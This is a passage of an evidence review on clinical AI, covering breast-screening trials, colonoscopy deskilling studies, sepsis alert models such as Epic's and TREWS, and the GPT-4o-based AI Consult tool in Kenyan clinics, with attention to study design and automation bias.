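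Cancer detection was 6.7 per 1,000 with AI and 5.7 without, an increase of 17.6% (5.7% to 30.8%). Recalls were about the same. In situ cancers accounted for more than half of the increase, rising from 0.8 to 1.4 per 1,000, while the rise in invasive cancers was not significant. Overdiagnosis is therefore a bigger concern here than in MASAI.

PRAIM was an observational study in which radiologists chose whether to use the AI software for each examination, and this caused a problem nobody had planned for. Some used the AI software to read examinations it had tagged "normal", then switched to their usual software for the rest, partly because it had better tools for examining suspicious images. The group without AI therefore included more of the women likely to have cancer. To correct for this, the researchers changed their analysis to give most weight to examinations that had a similar chance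 of being in either group, given the pair of radiologists and whether the AI had tagged the image.

Before the correction, detection was 6.4 per 1,000 with AI and 6.0 without, so more than half of the reported gain depends on the correction being right. The correction accounts for whether an examination had the "normal" tag, but the untagged examinations ranged from slightly doubtful to highly suspicious. If radiologists also chose their software according to how suspicious an untagged image looked, the estimate could be too high or too low. A check with a dummy intervention found almost no false effect (0.8%), which is reassuring, although the interval ran from −9.9% to 11.6%. At least one author is affiliated with Vara, the company that makes the software.

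| | MASAI | ScreenTrustCAD | PRAIM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shown before the first judgement | Risk score | Nothing from the AI | "Normal" tag, where it applies |
| Shown later | AI's marks | AI's score and marks, in the discussion | Warning, if the radiologist dismisses a highly suspicious image |
| Radiologists at first reading | One or two | One (calculated) | Two |
| Cancers per 1,000, with and without AI | 6.4 and 5.0 | 4.7 and 4.5 | 6.7 and 5.7 |
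| Basis of comparison | Random assignment | Same women, different readers | Radiologists' own choice, with correction |

The three protocols cannot be ranked by detection rate, because the women, countries and AI systems differed. Ciurescu, Buciu and colleagues (2026), in *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography*, pooled the studies published up to 2025. They found a 22% gain in detection in non-randomised studies and a 13% gain, which could have been due to chance, in randomised and paired trials. They point out that confounding would produce this pattern. This is a good reason for caution about PRAIM's result, but the pooled analysis included only three randomised or paired trials, and the gain was larger in MASAI than in PRAIM.

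PRAIM moderately supports showing a warning only after the radiologist has judged the image, but it does not support skipping the human reading of images the AI labels normal. Eisemann and colleagues calculated that skipping these readings would have kept almost all of the gain in detection and cut reading by 57%, but nobody has followed the women in the study long enough to count the cancers that the AI and the radiologists both missed.

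### Why wrong suggestions did so little visible harm

Conti, Capetti and colleagues (2026), in *Viewpoint on the Consequences and Mitigation of Cognitive Bias in the Radiological Interpretation*, describe how automation bias could lead to a missed cancer. In their example, a radiologist in a busy session sees that the AI has found nothing, signs the report quickly and overlooks a small tumour. Wrong AI suggestions have lowered radiologists' accuracy in reader experiments, including some with mammograms. The veterinary radiologists were much less accurate when the AI was wrong, partly because its flags influenced their answers.

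The screening studies found no such loss overall, probably in large part because the AI was seldom wrong about a woman who had cancer. In the study by Lehnen and colleagues, the AI scored 13 of the 115 cancers below 10, which amounts to fewer than one in every 1,000 examinations. Radiologists who deferred to it completely would have found 102 cancers, only three fewer than two radiologists found without it. Experiments with many deliberate errors measure how people respond to a wrong suggestion, but the result of a screening trial also depends on how rarely the AI is wrong and how much its correct suggestions help.

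The protocols probably helped as well. In MASAI the marks appeared at the end of the reading, in PRAIM the warning came after a first judgement, and in ScreenTrustCAD the first readers saw nothing from the AI. Radiologists were also willing to overrule the AI. In MASAI they recalled only 38.9% of the women with the highest risk scores, despite the instruction to recall all but the obvious false alarms.

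Despite the overall gain, the PRAIM figures hint that radiologists using AI missed some cancers in examinations it had tagged "normal". Among examinations with that tag, screening found 20 cancers in 154,891 with AI support and 25 in 107,164 without it. At the rate found without AI support, the AI group would have had about 36. Radiologists may have looked less carefully at images with the tag, and they read them faster, in a median of 16 seconds compared with 30 for images with neither a tag nor a warning. Chance or the radiologists' choice of software could also explain the difference. Even if automation bias caused the whole shortfall of 16, the protocol would still have increased detection overall, because the warnings led radiologists to find far more cancers than that.

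The loss would matter more if it fell on the most dangerous cancers. Four of the 13 cancers that the AI missed in the study by Lehnen and colleagues were triple-negative, an aggressive type, and three of those four had scores of 7 or lower. Under the MASAI protocol, each of those three would have gone to a single radiologist, who would have seen a low score and no marks. There is no sign that this happened often in MASAI, where screening found 16 triple-negative cancers with AI and 6 without. Still, a programme that shows scores or tags early should have radiologists read a random sample of low-risk images without them, to measure the effect. None of these studies measured it directly or tested whether radiologists become less skilled at reading images without AI, a question researchers have studied in colonoscopy.

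### Which programmes use which protocol

Regions and individual clinics have adopted AI faster than whole countries. *Prospective evaluation of artificial intelligence integration into breast cancer screening in multiple workflow settings* (2026) reports that, as of March 2026, AI was in use in the Danish Capital Region's screening programme, in Hungary and in some US clinics. According to ScienceBlog's *AI catches more breast cancers and cuts radiologist workload by nearly half*, several Swedish and Danish programmes have introduced it, largely because they lack staff, while Norway, Australia and the UK are running randomised trials. Neither source identifies a country that has made one AI protocol standard nationwide.

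*Over-detection and over-surveillance in breast screening* reports that cancer detection in Denmark rose from 7.0 to 8.2 per 1,000 and reading workload fell by 33.5%. The review attributes these results to the national programme, but they appear to come from the Capital Region.

In *ESR Essentials*, the recommendations of the European Society of Breast Imaging, Schiaffino, Bernardi and colleagues (2025) say that AI could partly replace one of two readers but that the best way to use it is unknown. They wrote before the results on interval cancers came out. They also advise that radiologists may overrule the AI without explaining why in their report. This saves some paperwork but makes it harder to learn from cases like the 93 correct recalls that the British readers overruled. Recording a short reason from a list, separately from the patient's report, would take a few seconds and let a programme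 find out which overrides were mistakes.

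## Colonoscopy: unaided skill after constant AI assistance

Several studies of colonoscopy have measured how well doctors who regularly use AI perform without it. In a colonoscopy, a doctor called an endoscopist inspects the large bowel with a flexible camera and removes adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. The usual measure of an endoscopist's work is the adenoma detection rate, the share of examinations that find at least one adenoma. Patients whose endoscopists have higher rates are less likely to develop bowel cancer afterwards.

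The AI works on the live video:

1. The endoscopist guides the camera to the far end of the bowel, usually switches on the AI there, and inspects the lining while slowly withdrawing the camera.
2. The AI draws a box around anything that looks like a polyp, a growth that may or may not be an adenoma. It may also make a sound.
3. The endoscopist decides whether to remove the growth or ignore the box.
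4. The clinic records the polyps and the laboratory's diagnosis.

The AI's advice is concurrent, so there is no record of which polyps the endoscopist would have noticed herself. The simplest way to measure her unaided skill is to switch off the AI for whole examinations.

### More adenomas, mostly small ones

Early trials found a large benefit. In 2020, Repici and colleagues reported that among 685 patients in Italy, the detection rate was 54.8% with AI and 40.4% without it. Sánchez notes that the gain came mainly from adenomas smaller than 10 mm.

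Later trials mostly found smaller gains in detection. Shinozaki, Watanabe and colleagues (2026), in *Comparative Performance of Artificial Intelligence‐Based Computer‐Aided Detection Systems for Colorectal Polyps*, pooled 48 randomised trials with 38,986 patients and estimated the effect of each device separately. GI Genius, the device used in the Italian trial, raised the detection rate by a relative 15% (95% credible interval 8% to 22%). From a starting rate of 40.4%, that would be a gain of 6 percentage points, compared with 14 in the Italian trial. The estimated relative increases were 18% for CADEYE and 26% for ENDO-AID, two other well-supported devices.

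The gain can be smaller still in routine practice. *Exploring the influence of endoscopist characteristics and artificial intelligence on adenoma detection* (2026) reports adenoma detection rates of 29.5% with AI and 27.3% without it in 17,604 examinations. AI made no significant difference to the detection of advanced adenomas, which are larger or more abnormal. *Computer-Assisted Colonoscopy in High–Adenoma Detection Rate Settings in a High-Risk Population* (Hsu, Kuo and colleagues, 2026), a randomised trial of 1,356 people at centres with high detection rates, found a significant gain only in an exploratory subgroup. That gain came from tiny adenomas and led to more frequent follow-up examinations.

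Finding more tiny adenomas may not prevent many cancers. Henry and East (2026), in *Artificial intelligence-supported polyp detection (CADe) at colonoscopy*, suggest that an endoscopist's adenoma detection rate predicts later cancer because it reflects how carefully the endoscopist inspects the bowel. Software can raise the rate by pointing out extra tiny adenomas without making the inspection more careful, so a higher rate may no longer predict fewer cancers.

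Expert bodies disagree about whether to recommend AI on this evidence. The European Society of Gastrointestinal Endoscopy (ESGE) recommends it only weakly, citing small benefits and a burden of overdiagnosis and extra follow-up. According to The Hospitalist (2025), the American Gastroenterological Association made no recommendation either way, and a panel of the medical journal *The BMJ* recommended against AI after reviewing the same evidence. If the benefit is this small, even a modest loss of unaided skill could cancel it.

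### A fall in detection at four Polish centres

Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, reported the first evidence of a loss of unaided skill after constant AI assistance. They studied 19 endoscopists, each of whom had performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies, at four Polish centres that introduced the AI system ENDO-AID in late 2021.

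1. For about three months before the introduction, the endoscopists worked without AI.
2. For about three months afterwards, the AI switched on or off automatically according to the date, so endoscopists worked with it on some days and without it on others.
3. The endoscopist made the decisions throughout.
4. The researchers later collected the findings from the clinics' records. They left out each centre's first 100 examinations after the introduction, to give the endoscopists time to get used to the AI.

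| | Examinations | Adenoma detection rate |
|---|---|---|
| Before the introduction, no AI | 795 | 28.4% |
| After the introduction, AI off | 648 | 22.4% |
| After the introduction, AI on | 734 | 25.3% |

Unaided detection fell by 6.0 points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5), and the fall remained significant after adjustment for patients' age and sex. Budzyń and colleagues think that people who get used to support become less motivated, less focused and less responsible when deciding without it. They cite an experiment in which endoscopists moved their eyes less when using AI.

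Experiments with chatbots suggest one way such dependence could start. Spatola (2024), in *The efficiency-accountability tradeoff in AI integration*, found that people solving reasoning problems relied more on a chatbot that gave direct answers than on one that gave instructions. A box around a polyp is also a direct answer. But these experiments support only part of the explanation, because relying on a tool while it is available is different from losing the skill to work without it.

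The Polish clinics also became much busier, with the number of examinations in the study rising from 795 before the introduction of AI to 1,382 after it. Poland suspended its colonoscopy screening programme in January 2022, which freed the centres to take more patients from their waiting lists. Endoscopists may simply have hurried, but the study had no data on how long they spent inspecting the bowel.

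The mix of patients also changed. More were men, which should have raised the detection rate, but the median age fell from 62 to 59, which should have lowered it. The age adjustment only separated patients under 60 from the rest, and the reason for the examination was unknown for 37% of patients. Some of the fall may also be regression to the mean, the tendency of unusually high results to be followed by more ordinary ones. Detection rates fell most at the two centres where they were initially highest. Among the five women endoscopists, detection fell from 37.5% to 22.4%, while among the 14 men it fell from 25.2% to 22.4%. The five women account for about two-thirds of the overall fall.

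The detection rate with the AI on is another reason for doubt. If ENDO-AID had raised detection by 26%, as in the pooled trials, endoscopists with unchanged skill should have reached about 36% when using it. They reached 25.3%, slightly less than before they had any AI. Constant support could have made them less careful even with the AI on, but busier clinics or different patients could also have lowered detection both with and without it.

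The researchers became more cautious over time. They told The Hospitalist that the fall "points to a genuine change in behavior". In December 2025 they replied to several letters, including one by van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025), also titled *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*. In the reply, they called their work "hypothesis-generating" and said that new trials must establish whether the effect is real. Their caution is reasonable because this was a before-and-after study in which many things changed at once.

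### No lasting loss in Norway

A larger study found no loss of skill after endoscopists stopped using AI. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, followed 13 endoscopists through 5,013 examinations at three Norwegian clinics. Mori also worked on the Polish study.

1. Each endoscopist first worked without AI, aiming for at least 100 examinations.
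2. The endoscopist then did a similar number with GI Genius, and made every decision about its boxes.
3. The clinic removed the AI, and the endoscopist did a third set without it.
4. A national registry recorded whether each examination found a polyp of at least 5 mm, as estimated by the endoscopist.

| Examinations that found a polyp of at least 5 mm | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
|---|---|---|---|
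| Seven less experienced endoscopists | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| Six experienced endoscopists | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

AI helped the less experienced endoscopists while they used it. Neither group's unaided detection changed significantly between the first and third phases, but the confidence intervals are consistent with a fall of about five percentage points in either group, nearly as large as the fall in the Polish study. The study also needed more examinations than planned. Its sample-size calculation gave 688 per phase to detect a change from 30% to 35%, but the standard formula gives nearly 1,400.

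Both findings could be correct. The Polish endoscopists were still using AI on other days, whereas the Norwegians had stopped, so Pedersen and colleagues suggest that any loss of skill may fade after endoscopists stop using AI. The studies also used different measures. The number of advanced adenomas per examination did not change in Poland, so the fall in detection there probably came from smaller growths, many of which the Norwegian measure would not have counted. The experienced Norwegians also gained nothing from the AI. They may have paid it little attention and, if so, had little reason to become dependent on it.

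The members of the less experienced group were still learning, so practice could have hidden a loss caused by the AI. Their third-phase examinations took place an average of 17 months after those in the first phase. Three of the seven did no more than 25 examinations in the third phase.

Studies of longer use and of training also give some reassurance. In a three-year Japanese study by Okumura and colleagues, endoscopists worked both with and without AI, and their unaided detection did not decline. *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training* (Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues, 2025), a retrospective study of six endoscopists, reports that training with AI improved later performance. In the Japanese study, however, endoscopists found invasive cancer in 1.8% of examinations without AI and 0.7% of those with it. Henry and East suggest from these data that the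 AI may distract endoscopists from serious lesions by drawing attention to trivial ones.

The Japanese researchers replied in *Reply to Henry and East* (2026) that the cancers averaged about 2 cm across and that differences between the two groups of patients were a more likely cause. This explanation is better, because an experienced endoscopist would rarely miss a growth that size because of a box elsewhere on the screen. But if the groups differed that much, the study also gives less reassurance about skill.

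### Why most trials miss a change in skill

A trial can measure the benefit of AI accurately on the day and still mislead a hospital about its effect over several years. Wang and Baiocchi (2026), in *Evaluating Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making Over Repeated Algorithm Exposure*, explain why by separating four effects. Write Y(past, now) for the average result of doctors with a given history of AI use, working with the AI on or off now:

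Immediate effect = Y(never, on) − Y(never, off)

Habituation effect = Y(always, on) − Y(never, on)

Global effect = Y(always, on) − Y(never, off)

Skilling effect = Y(always, off) − Y(never, off)

Before adopting AI, a hospital needs to know the global effect, which is the immediate effect plus the habituation effect. A short trial with doctors new to the AI measures mostly the immediate effect, because habits have had little time to change. A longer trial that never takes the AI away cannot measure the skilling effect.

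Randomising examinations rather than doctors causes a further error, because the same doctor then works in both arms. Once she is used to the AI, her unaided examinations no longer show what she would have achieved had she never used it. In the extreme case, the trial estimates

Y(always, on) − Y(always, off) = global effect − skilling effect.

If AI use has reduced unaided skill, the skilling effect is negative and the trial overstates the benefit. The Polish figures show how large the error would be if AI had caused the whole fall, which is doubtful. The rate on AI-on days was 2.9 percentage points higher than on AI-off days (25.3% against 22.4%), but 3.1 points lower than in the period before AI. Budzyń and colleagues suggest that some of the benefit in earlier randomised trials could have come from a fall in unaided skill.

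Wang and Baiocchi reviewed 274 randomised trials of algorithmic assistance and found that only 51 dealt with changes in behaviour over time. They recommend randomising the decision-makers into a "stepped double wedge":

1. Some people use the AI throughout, and others never use it.
2. Others start without it and receive it at staggered dates.
3. The rest start with it and lose it at staggered dates.
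4. The software keeps running silently when its advice is hidden, so the researchers can record what it would have recommended.

Comparing people who have just lost the AI with people who, on the same date, have never had it measures the skilling effect. Comparing people who have used it throughout with those who have just received it measures the habituation effect. A sudden rise in workload would affect all the groups, so researchers would be much less likely to mistake it for a loss of skill. The Norwegian study took the AI away but had no group that never used it, so it could not separate the effect of AI from the effect of time.

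The design needs many participants. Dividing nineteen endoscopists among the groups would leave only a handful in each, and Wang and Baiocchi acknowledge that the estimates become less precise as the bias falls. The method also assumes that the software stays the same throughout the trial.

### Unaided days, first judgements and audits

Some change in skill may be acceptable. Van de Sande and colleagues distinguish automation bias from "skill reallocation", in which people practise a task less because a tool does it reliably, and focus on other tasks instead. For example, an endoscopist might spend less effort scanning for polyps and more on exposing hidden parts of the bowel. Van de Sande and colleagues argue that reallocation becomes unsafe when a hospital fails to preserve the skills it needs when the AI is absent or wrong.

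They propose scheduling routine or simulated work with the AI off, and auditing performance with and without it separately. In another letter, Levartovsky and Kopylov propose unaided sessions for trainees. None of the colonoscopy studies compared endoscopists who had such sessions with those who did not. The Polish centres already had regular AI-off days, and detection fell on those days. If the fall was a real loss of skill, unaided days alone did not prevent it. The Japanese endoscopists also alternated between aided and unaided work and kept their skill, so the evidence does not show how much unaided practice is enough.

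In a human-first version, the endoscopist would inspect a stretch of bowel and record any polyps before switching on the AI and looking again. This would supply the missing record of unaided judgement, but it would lengthen the examination, and none of these studies tested whether it preserves skill. In a quicker variant, the AI would run silently and show a box only if the endoscopist seemed to be moving past a polyp, much like the late warnings in the German breast-screening study. That too would need testing, since endoscopists might become careless if a warning always came in time.

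Measuring unaided performance is the most practical of the three remedies, and the Polish and Norwegian studies show that clinics can do it with records they already keep. It detects a loss of skill rather than preventing one, and it takes many examinations. If the true rate is 28%, an estimate from 100 unaided examinations may be off by about nine percentage points either way. Reliably detecting a fall of six points takes roughly 800 examinations before a centre introduces AI and 800 after. Centres should therefore pool their endoscopists' results and avoid judging individuals on small changes.

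The case gives moderate support to measuring unaided detection before adopting AI and at intervals afterwards, even though the evidence for a loss of skill is weak. The software should assign the unaided days, because endoscopists might otherwise switch the AI on for difficult patients. The clinic should also record inspection times and the reason for each examination. These records would have settled much of the argument about the Polish results. The added risk to patients would be small. If a centre did 100 of every 1,000 examinations without AI, the pooled trial results imply that it would miss adenomas in about four to seven more patients, and most of those adenomas would be small.

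## Alerts in hospitals and clinics: AI that interrupts

Colonoscopy software marks the video throughout the examination. Other systems run in the background and interrupt only when a score or a suspected error crosses a threshold. The late warnings in the German breast-screening study worked this way. Hospitals often use such systems to look for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection that damages the organs. Early treatment can save lives, and no nurse can recheck every patient's record every few minutes. Whether the software helps depends on how often it raises false alarms and how staff respond to its alerts.

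### How many alerts are false

The share of alerts that are false depends on how common the condition is, on the software's sensitivity and on its specificity, the share of patients without the condition who trigger no alert. Suppose that 7 in 100 patients develop sepsis, and that the software has a sensitivity of 60% and a specificity of 88%. These values are close to what Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, measured at a university hospital in Oregon. For 1,000 patients they give:

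| | Sepsis | No sepsis | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alert | 42 | 112 | 154 |
| No alert | 28 | 818 | 846 |
| Total | 70 | 930 | 1,000 |

The software is right about 860 of the 1,000 patients, yet 112 of its 154 alerts (73%) are false. The share of alerts that are right is the positive predictive value:

PPV = ps / [ps + (1 − p)(1 − f)],

where p is the share of patients who have the condition, s is the sensitivity and f is the specificity. Here the PPV is 27%. It is low because patients without sepsis outnumber those with it by 13 to 1, so even a small error rate among them produces many alerts. If only 2 in 100 patients developed sepsis, the same software would raise 12 true alerts and 118 false ones, and 91% would be false.

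A hospital can lower the threshold to catch more cases. If this raises sensitivity to 80% and reduces specificity to 70%, the software flags 56 of the 70 patients with sepsis, but also 279 patients without it. People who receive many false alerts tend to stop responding to alerts, a problem known as alert fatigue. If staff act on 90% of alerts at the original threshold but only 60% at the lower one, they reach 38 patients with sepsis at the original threshold and 34 at the lower one. These response rates are invented, but a hospital that considers only sensitivity when it sets a threshold can easily choose the setting that helps fewer patients.

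Counting patients also understates the number of interruptions. The model that Wong and colleagues tested recalculates each patient's score every 15 minutes, so one patient can trigger many alerts. At the Oregon hospital, 26% of the patients who crossed the threshold developed sepsis, but sepsis began within 12 hours after only 4% of the individual scores above the threshold. Across the study's four health systems, staff would have had to deal with 21 to 35 alerts for each case that began in the next 12 hours. Suppressing repeat alerts for eight hours would greatly reduce the number of alerts, but most of the rest would still be false.

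### The Epic Sepsis Model, old and new

That model is the second version of the Epic Sepsis Model, which Epic Systems, a US supplier of electronic patient records, builds into its software. The protocol leaves the response almost entirely to staff:

1. The model gives every patient a score from 0 to 100, based on the patient's record.
2. If the score crosses the hospital's threshold, staff receive an alert.
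3. Staff decide whether to examine, test or treat the patient.
4. The hospital's system stores the scores and any orders for tests and antibiotics. It has no separate record of what staff thought before the alert.

Epic released the first version in 2018, and hundreds of US hospitals adopted it. In 2021, Wong and others published a test of it on patients outside the developer's data. Sánchez gives the area under the curve (AUC) as 0.63. The AUC is the probability that the model scores a patient who develops sepsis higher than one who does not, so 0.5 is no better than chance and 1 is perfect. The review *Machine Learning and Artificial Intelligence in Intensive Care Medicine* gives a sensitivity of 33%, which means the model missed two-thirds of the cases, and a PPV of 12%. If 7% of patients had sepsis, these figures imply that about 19% of all patients triggered an alert. Alerts on a random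 19% of patients would have caught about 19% of the cases, compared with the model's 33%.

Other hospitals got different results. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* reports AUCs from 0.47 to 0.83 for the first version. Some of this spread probably comes from when researchers looked at the score. The first version used antibiotics as an input, so a score could rise because a doctor already suspected an infection. *When the algorithm passes the test but fails the patient* (2026) reports that performance fell from 87% to 63% when researchers used only data from before clinicians suspected sepsis, and to 53% with only data from before a blood culture order. The article presents these figures as shares of cases identified, but they are probably AUC values. If so, the model was close to chance at the point where a warning would have been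 most useful. The article also reports that staff at one large health system acknowledged only 13% of the model's alerts in 2023, and attributes this to alert fatigue and workload as much as to the model.

The second version, from 2022, is better. Wong and colleagues tested it on 227,091 hospital visits at four US health systems, after each system had tuned it on its own past patients. The AUC ranged from 0.82 to 0.92, compared with 0.65 to 0.84 for the first version, which ran silently alongside it. With thresholds that caught 60% of cases, the PPV was 13% to 26%, compared with 7% to 14%. When the new model was right, its alert typically came 1.4 to 7.1 hours before the clinician's first order for antibiotics, a culture or a lactate test, so the alerts don't only reflect suspicions that doctors have already acted on.

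The 60% somewhat overstates the share of sepsis cases the model flags. The model cannot give a reliable score in the first hour, before a blood count is available, so the study excluded patients who developed sepsis in that time. These patients made up 30% of all sepsis cases at the University of Michigan, which means the model flagged about 42% of the total there. The study also identified sepsis partly from orders for cultures and antibiotics, which an alert may prompt, and it did not measure whether patients did better.

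The score that caught 60% of cases was 14 at Michigan and 37 at Emory Healthcare in Atlanta. A hospital that copied another's threshold could therefore miss many more cases than it expected or overwhelm its staff with alerts. This strongly supports running the software silently on local patients first and using the results to set the threshold. It also gives hospitals a reason to check which version they have, since more than 100 organisations were still using the first version in August 2025.

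### TREWS and the value of a prompt answer

The Targeted Real-time Early Warning System (TREWS), which researchers at Johns Hopkins University developed with nurses and doctors, has a protocol that calls for an answer to each alert:

1. The software estimates each patient's risk of sepsis from the record. At clinicians' request, it waits for a sign of organ dysfunction before it raises an alert.
2. A clinician opens the alert and enters an evaluation, which confirms or dismisses sepsis.
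3. The clinician decides on treatment.
4. The system records the alert, the evaluation and the time of each.

*Human–machine teaming is key to AI adoption* reports that TREWS raised 31,591 alerts in 469,419 hospital visits. Clinicians evaluated 89% of them, 73% within three hours, and confirmed sepsis in 38% of those they evaluated. The sensitivity was 82%. Waiting for organ dysfunction before alerting probably delayed some warnings but reduced false alarms. The 38% is not directly comparable with the PPV of Epic's model, because clinicians who had just seen the alert decided what counted as sepsis.

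In 2022, Adams and colleagues reported on 6,877 patients with sepsis at five hospitals, all flagged by TREWS before they received antibiotics. According to Physician's Weekly, patients whose alert a clinician confirmed within three hours had an adjusted in-hospital death rate 3.3 percentage points lower than the others (18.7% lower in relative terms). They also had less organ failure and shorter stays.

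Every patient in this comparison had an alert, so it cannot show what would have happened without TREWS. It compares quick confirmation with slow or no confirmation, and whatever makes clinicians slow may also make patients more likely to die. Freethink's *A sepsis-catching AI has proven effective in hospitals* gives the example of a small or overwhelmed care team. Suppose that confirming an alert has no effect at all, and that 200 patients are divided equally between well-staffed and short-staffed wards:

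| | Death rate | Confirmed quickly | Not confirmed quickly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Well-staffed wards | 12% | 80 patients | 20 patients |
| Short-staffed wards | 20% | 40 patients | 60 patients |
| Overall death rate | | 14.7% | 18.0% |

The gap is 3.3 points, the same as in the study, and staffing explains all of it. The researchers adjusted for how ill patients were and how they presented, but that does not remove a difference in staffing. A patient with unusual symptoms might also wait longer for a confirmation and be harder to treat. The bias could also be in the opposite direction, if clinicians respond fastest to the patients who look most likely to die. *When the algorithm passes the test but fails the patient* calls the study a trial that showed reduced mortality, which overstates the evidence because nobody assigned patients or hospitals to go without the alerts.

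*Advances in Data-Driven Early Warning Systems for Sepsis Recognition and Intervention* describes a randomised trial that measured an earlier step, the speed of treatment. At one centre in Thailand, 68% of sepsis patients received antibiotics within an hour of arrival with a machine-learning alert, compared with about 60% without it. It is therefore reasonable to think that sepsis alerts speed up treatment. It is also plausible that TREWS saves lives, but the evidence for that is weak.

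### AI Consult in Kenyan clinics

Sepsis alerts look for a single condition. AI Consult, a tool at the Penda Health clinics in Nairobi, uses a language model to check the whole visit. Most of the clinicians there are clinical officers, who have three years of training and a year's internship and see patients on their own. Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues (2025), in *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care*, describe the protocol:

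1. The clinician examines the patient and types notes, test orders, a diagnosis and prescriptions into the electronic record.
2. Each time the clinician leaves one of these fields, the software sends the record so far to GPT-4o, which returns a colour, a reason and a suggested action.
3. Green appears as a tick. Yellow, for moderate concerns, appears as a bell that the clinician may open or ignore. Red, for serious concerns, opens a window that the clinician must acknowledge before continuing.
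4. The clinician decides whether to change anything. A change triggers a new check.
5. The software records the entries, the responses and the final state of the notes.

The clinician writes each entry before the AI comments on it, so this is a human-first protocol applied several times in one visit. WEMU's *This AI tool promises a 'second sight of eyes' to clinicians* (2026) describes a yellow alert for a four-month-old boy with a fever and a stuffy nose. The clinical officer thought he had a cold. The alert flagged his fast heart rate, and she heard a murmur when she listened to his heart. A specialist later confirmed a heart defect.

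Penda randomly gave half of its clinicians access to the tool between January and April 2025. For the other half, the software ran silently and recorded what it would have shown. The study covered 106 clinicians at 15 clinics. Its stated total is 39,849 visits, but the two groups add up to 39,579. Unlike the trials of language models on written cases, it followed real patients. A panel of 108 physicians, who did not know which clinicians had the tool, rated the notes from 5,666 randomly selected visits.

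| Reduction in errors with AI Consult | First month | Following seven weeks (95% confidence interval) |
|---|---|---|
| History-taking | 17% | 32% (22% to 41%) |
| Choice of tests | 14% | 10% (1% to 19%) |
| Diagnosis | 6% | 16% (7% to 24%) |
| Treatment | 4% | 13% (7% to 18%) |

The later figures amount to about 5.5 fewer diagnostic errors and 7.2 fewer treatment errors per 100 visits. The panel still found a treatment error in about half of the visits with AI.

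The main weakness is that the panel judged care from notes rather than by seeing patients. AI Consult prompts clinicians to write more, and by the end their notes had a median of 600 characters, versus 490 in the other group. A physician who reads a fuller note may see fewer errors even if the patient received the same care. Physicians who rated the same visit also agreed only modestly on whether it contained an error. OpenAI, which makes GPT-4o, funded the study and took part in the analysis. *Does LLM Assistance Improve Healthcare Delivery?* (Abaluck, Pless and colleagues, 2026) addressed the problem of judging notes by having physicians on site in two Nigerian clinics assess care plans without knowing which ones health workers had revised after AI feedback.

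Eight days after the visit, 3.8% of patients in the AI group and 4.3% of the others said they were not feeling better. The difference could easily be due to chance, and Penda reached fewer than 40% of patients for this follow-up. Staff filed 12 safety reports during the study, and reviewers found none in which the AI's advice had caused harm. In one report, a young adult with chest pain died after a visit in which the software had produced several red alerts that the clinician could not see. In another, an infant with low oxygen died after red alerts that the clinician may never have seen, because the alert windows did not yet appear reliably.

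The median visit also took about a quarter longer with AI Consult (16.4 minutes, compared with 13.0 without it). The extra time matters in a busy clinic, though some of it went into correcting errors.

Even when the final check of treatment showed a green tick, the panel found treatment errors in 34% of visits, compared with 54% for yellow and 68% for red. For the choice of tests, the colour was unrelated to errors. Clinicians who take a green tick as approval will therefore miss many mistakes. Counting false alerts would not detect this form of automation bias.

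### A randomised trial measures patient outcomes

In a later trial, Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues (2026, *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*) randomly assigned 103 clinical officers at 16 Penda clinics to work with or without AI Consult. They enrolled 9,691 patients between April and July 2025. The protocol was essentially the same as before, but the researchers added no incentives for heeding the alerts. The main outcome was treatment failure within 14 days, which included return visits for unresolved symptoms, emergency care and death.

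Treatment failed for 102 of 4,693 patients with AI (2.2%) and 94 of 4,654 without it (2.0%). After adjustment for the clinic and the clinical officer, the odds of failure were 23% lower with AI, with a confidence interval from 45% lower to 8% higher. The adjustment reverses the direction of the result, perhaps because patients were unevenly spread across clinics, with one clinic supplying 23% of the AI group and 9% of the other group. WEMU reports a 23% decrease in treatment failures that was not statistically significant, but omits that the raw rate was slightly higher with AI.

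The trial was large enough to reliably detect only a halving of treatment failures, from 2% to 1%. That was a lot to expect from a tool that had reduced treatment errors by 13% in the earlier study, especially since many patients in primary care recover whatever the clinician does. Bilal Mateen, one of the researchers, told WEMU that a trial would need about 139,000 people to detect a meaningful difference. The result rules out a large benefit over two weeks but leaves a modest one possible.

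Six Kenyan family physicians again rated the notes more highly with AI. The odds of a better rating were 74% higher for the diagnosis and 71% higher for the treatment plan. But clinicians could copy the AI's suggestions into the record, so the physicians may partly have been grading the AI's own text. Outcomes that depended less on the notes, including correct antibiotic use and new diagnoses of high blood pressure, mostly did not change. Antibiotic costs fell by 15 US cents per patient, more than the 4 cents the model cost to run.

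The physicians also reviewed 1,000 red alerts. They rated the advice safe and appropriate in 918 and unsafe or inappropriate in 42. Clinicians followed the advice fully in 195 cases, partly in 573 and not at all in 232. The physicians considered the clinician's response unjustified in 716 cases, and in at least 634 of these they had rated the advice safe and appropriate. Under-reliance was much more common than over-reliance, even though the clinicians had to look at every red alert.

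### Why staff act on some alerts and ignore others

An alert is most useful after a clinician has thought about the case but before anyone has acted on it. Penda first planned to check the record when a patient left for the pharmacy or laboratory. By then, the clinician had usually explained the plan to the patient and found it awkward to take back, so Penda ran the checks when the clinician finished each field instead. Alerts still came too late when clinicians wrote their notes after the patient had gone, and Penda had to coach them to write during the visit. The tool also slowed down as more clinicians used it, until engineers reduced the average response time to under three seconds.

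If clinicians choose when to ask for feedback, the AI does not interrupt them, but some consultations go unchecked. An earlier version of AI Consult gave feedback only when a clinician clicked a button, and *Safety of a large language model-based clinical decision support system* reports that clinicians used it in 46.8% of 78,366 consultations. Clinicians have little reason to ask when they do not suspect a mistake, which is when an alert could help most.

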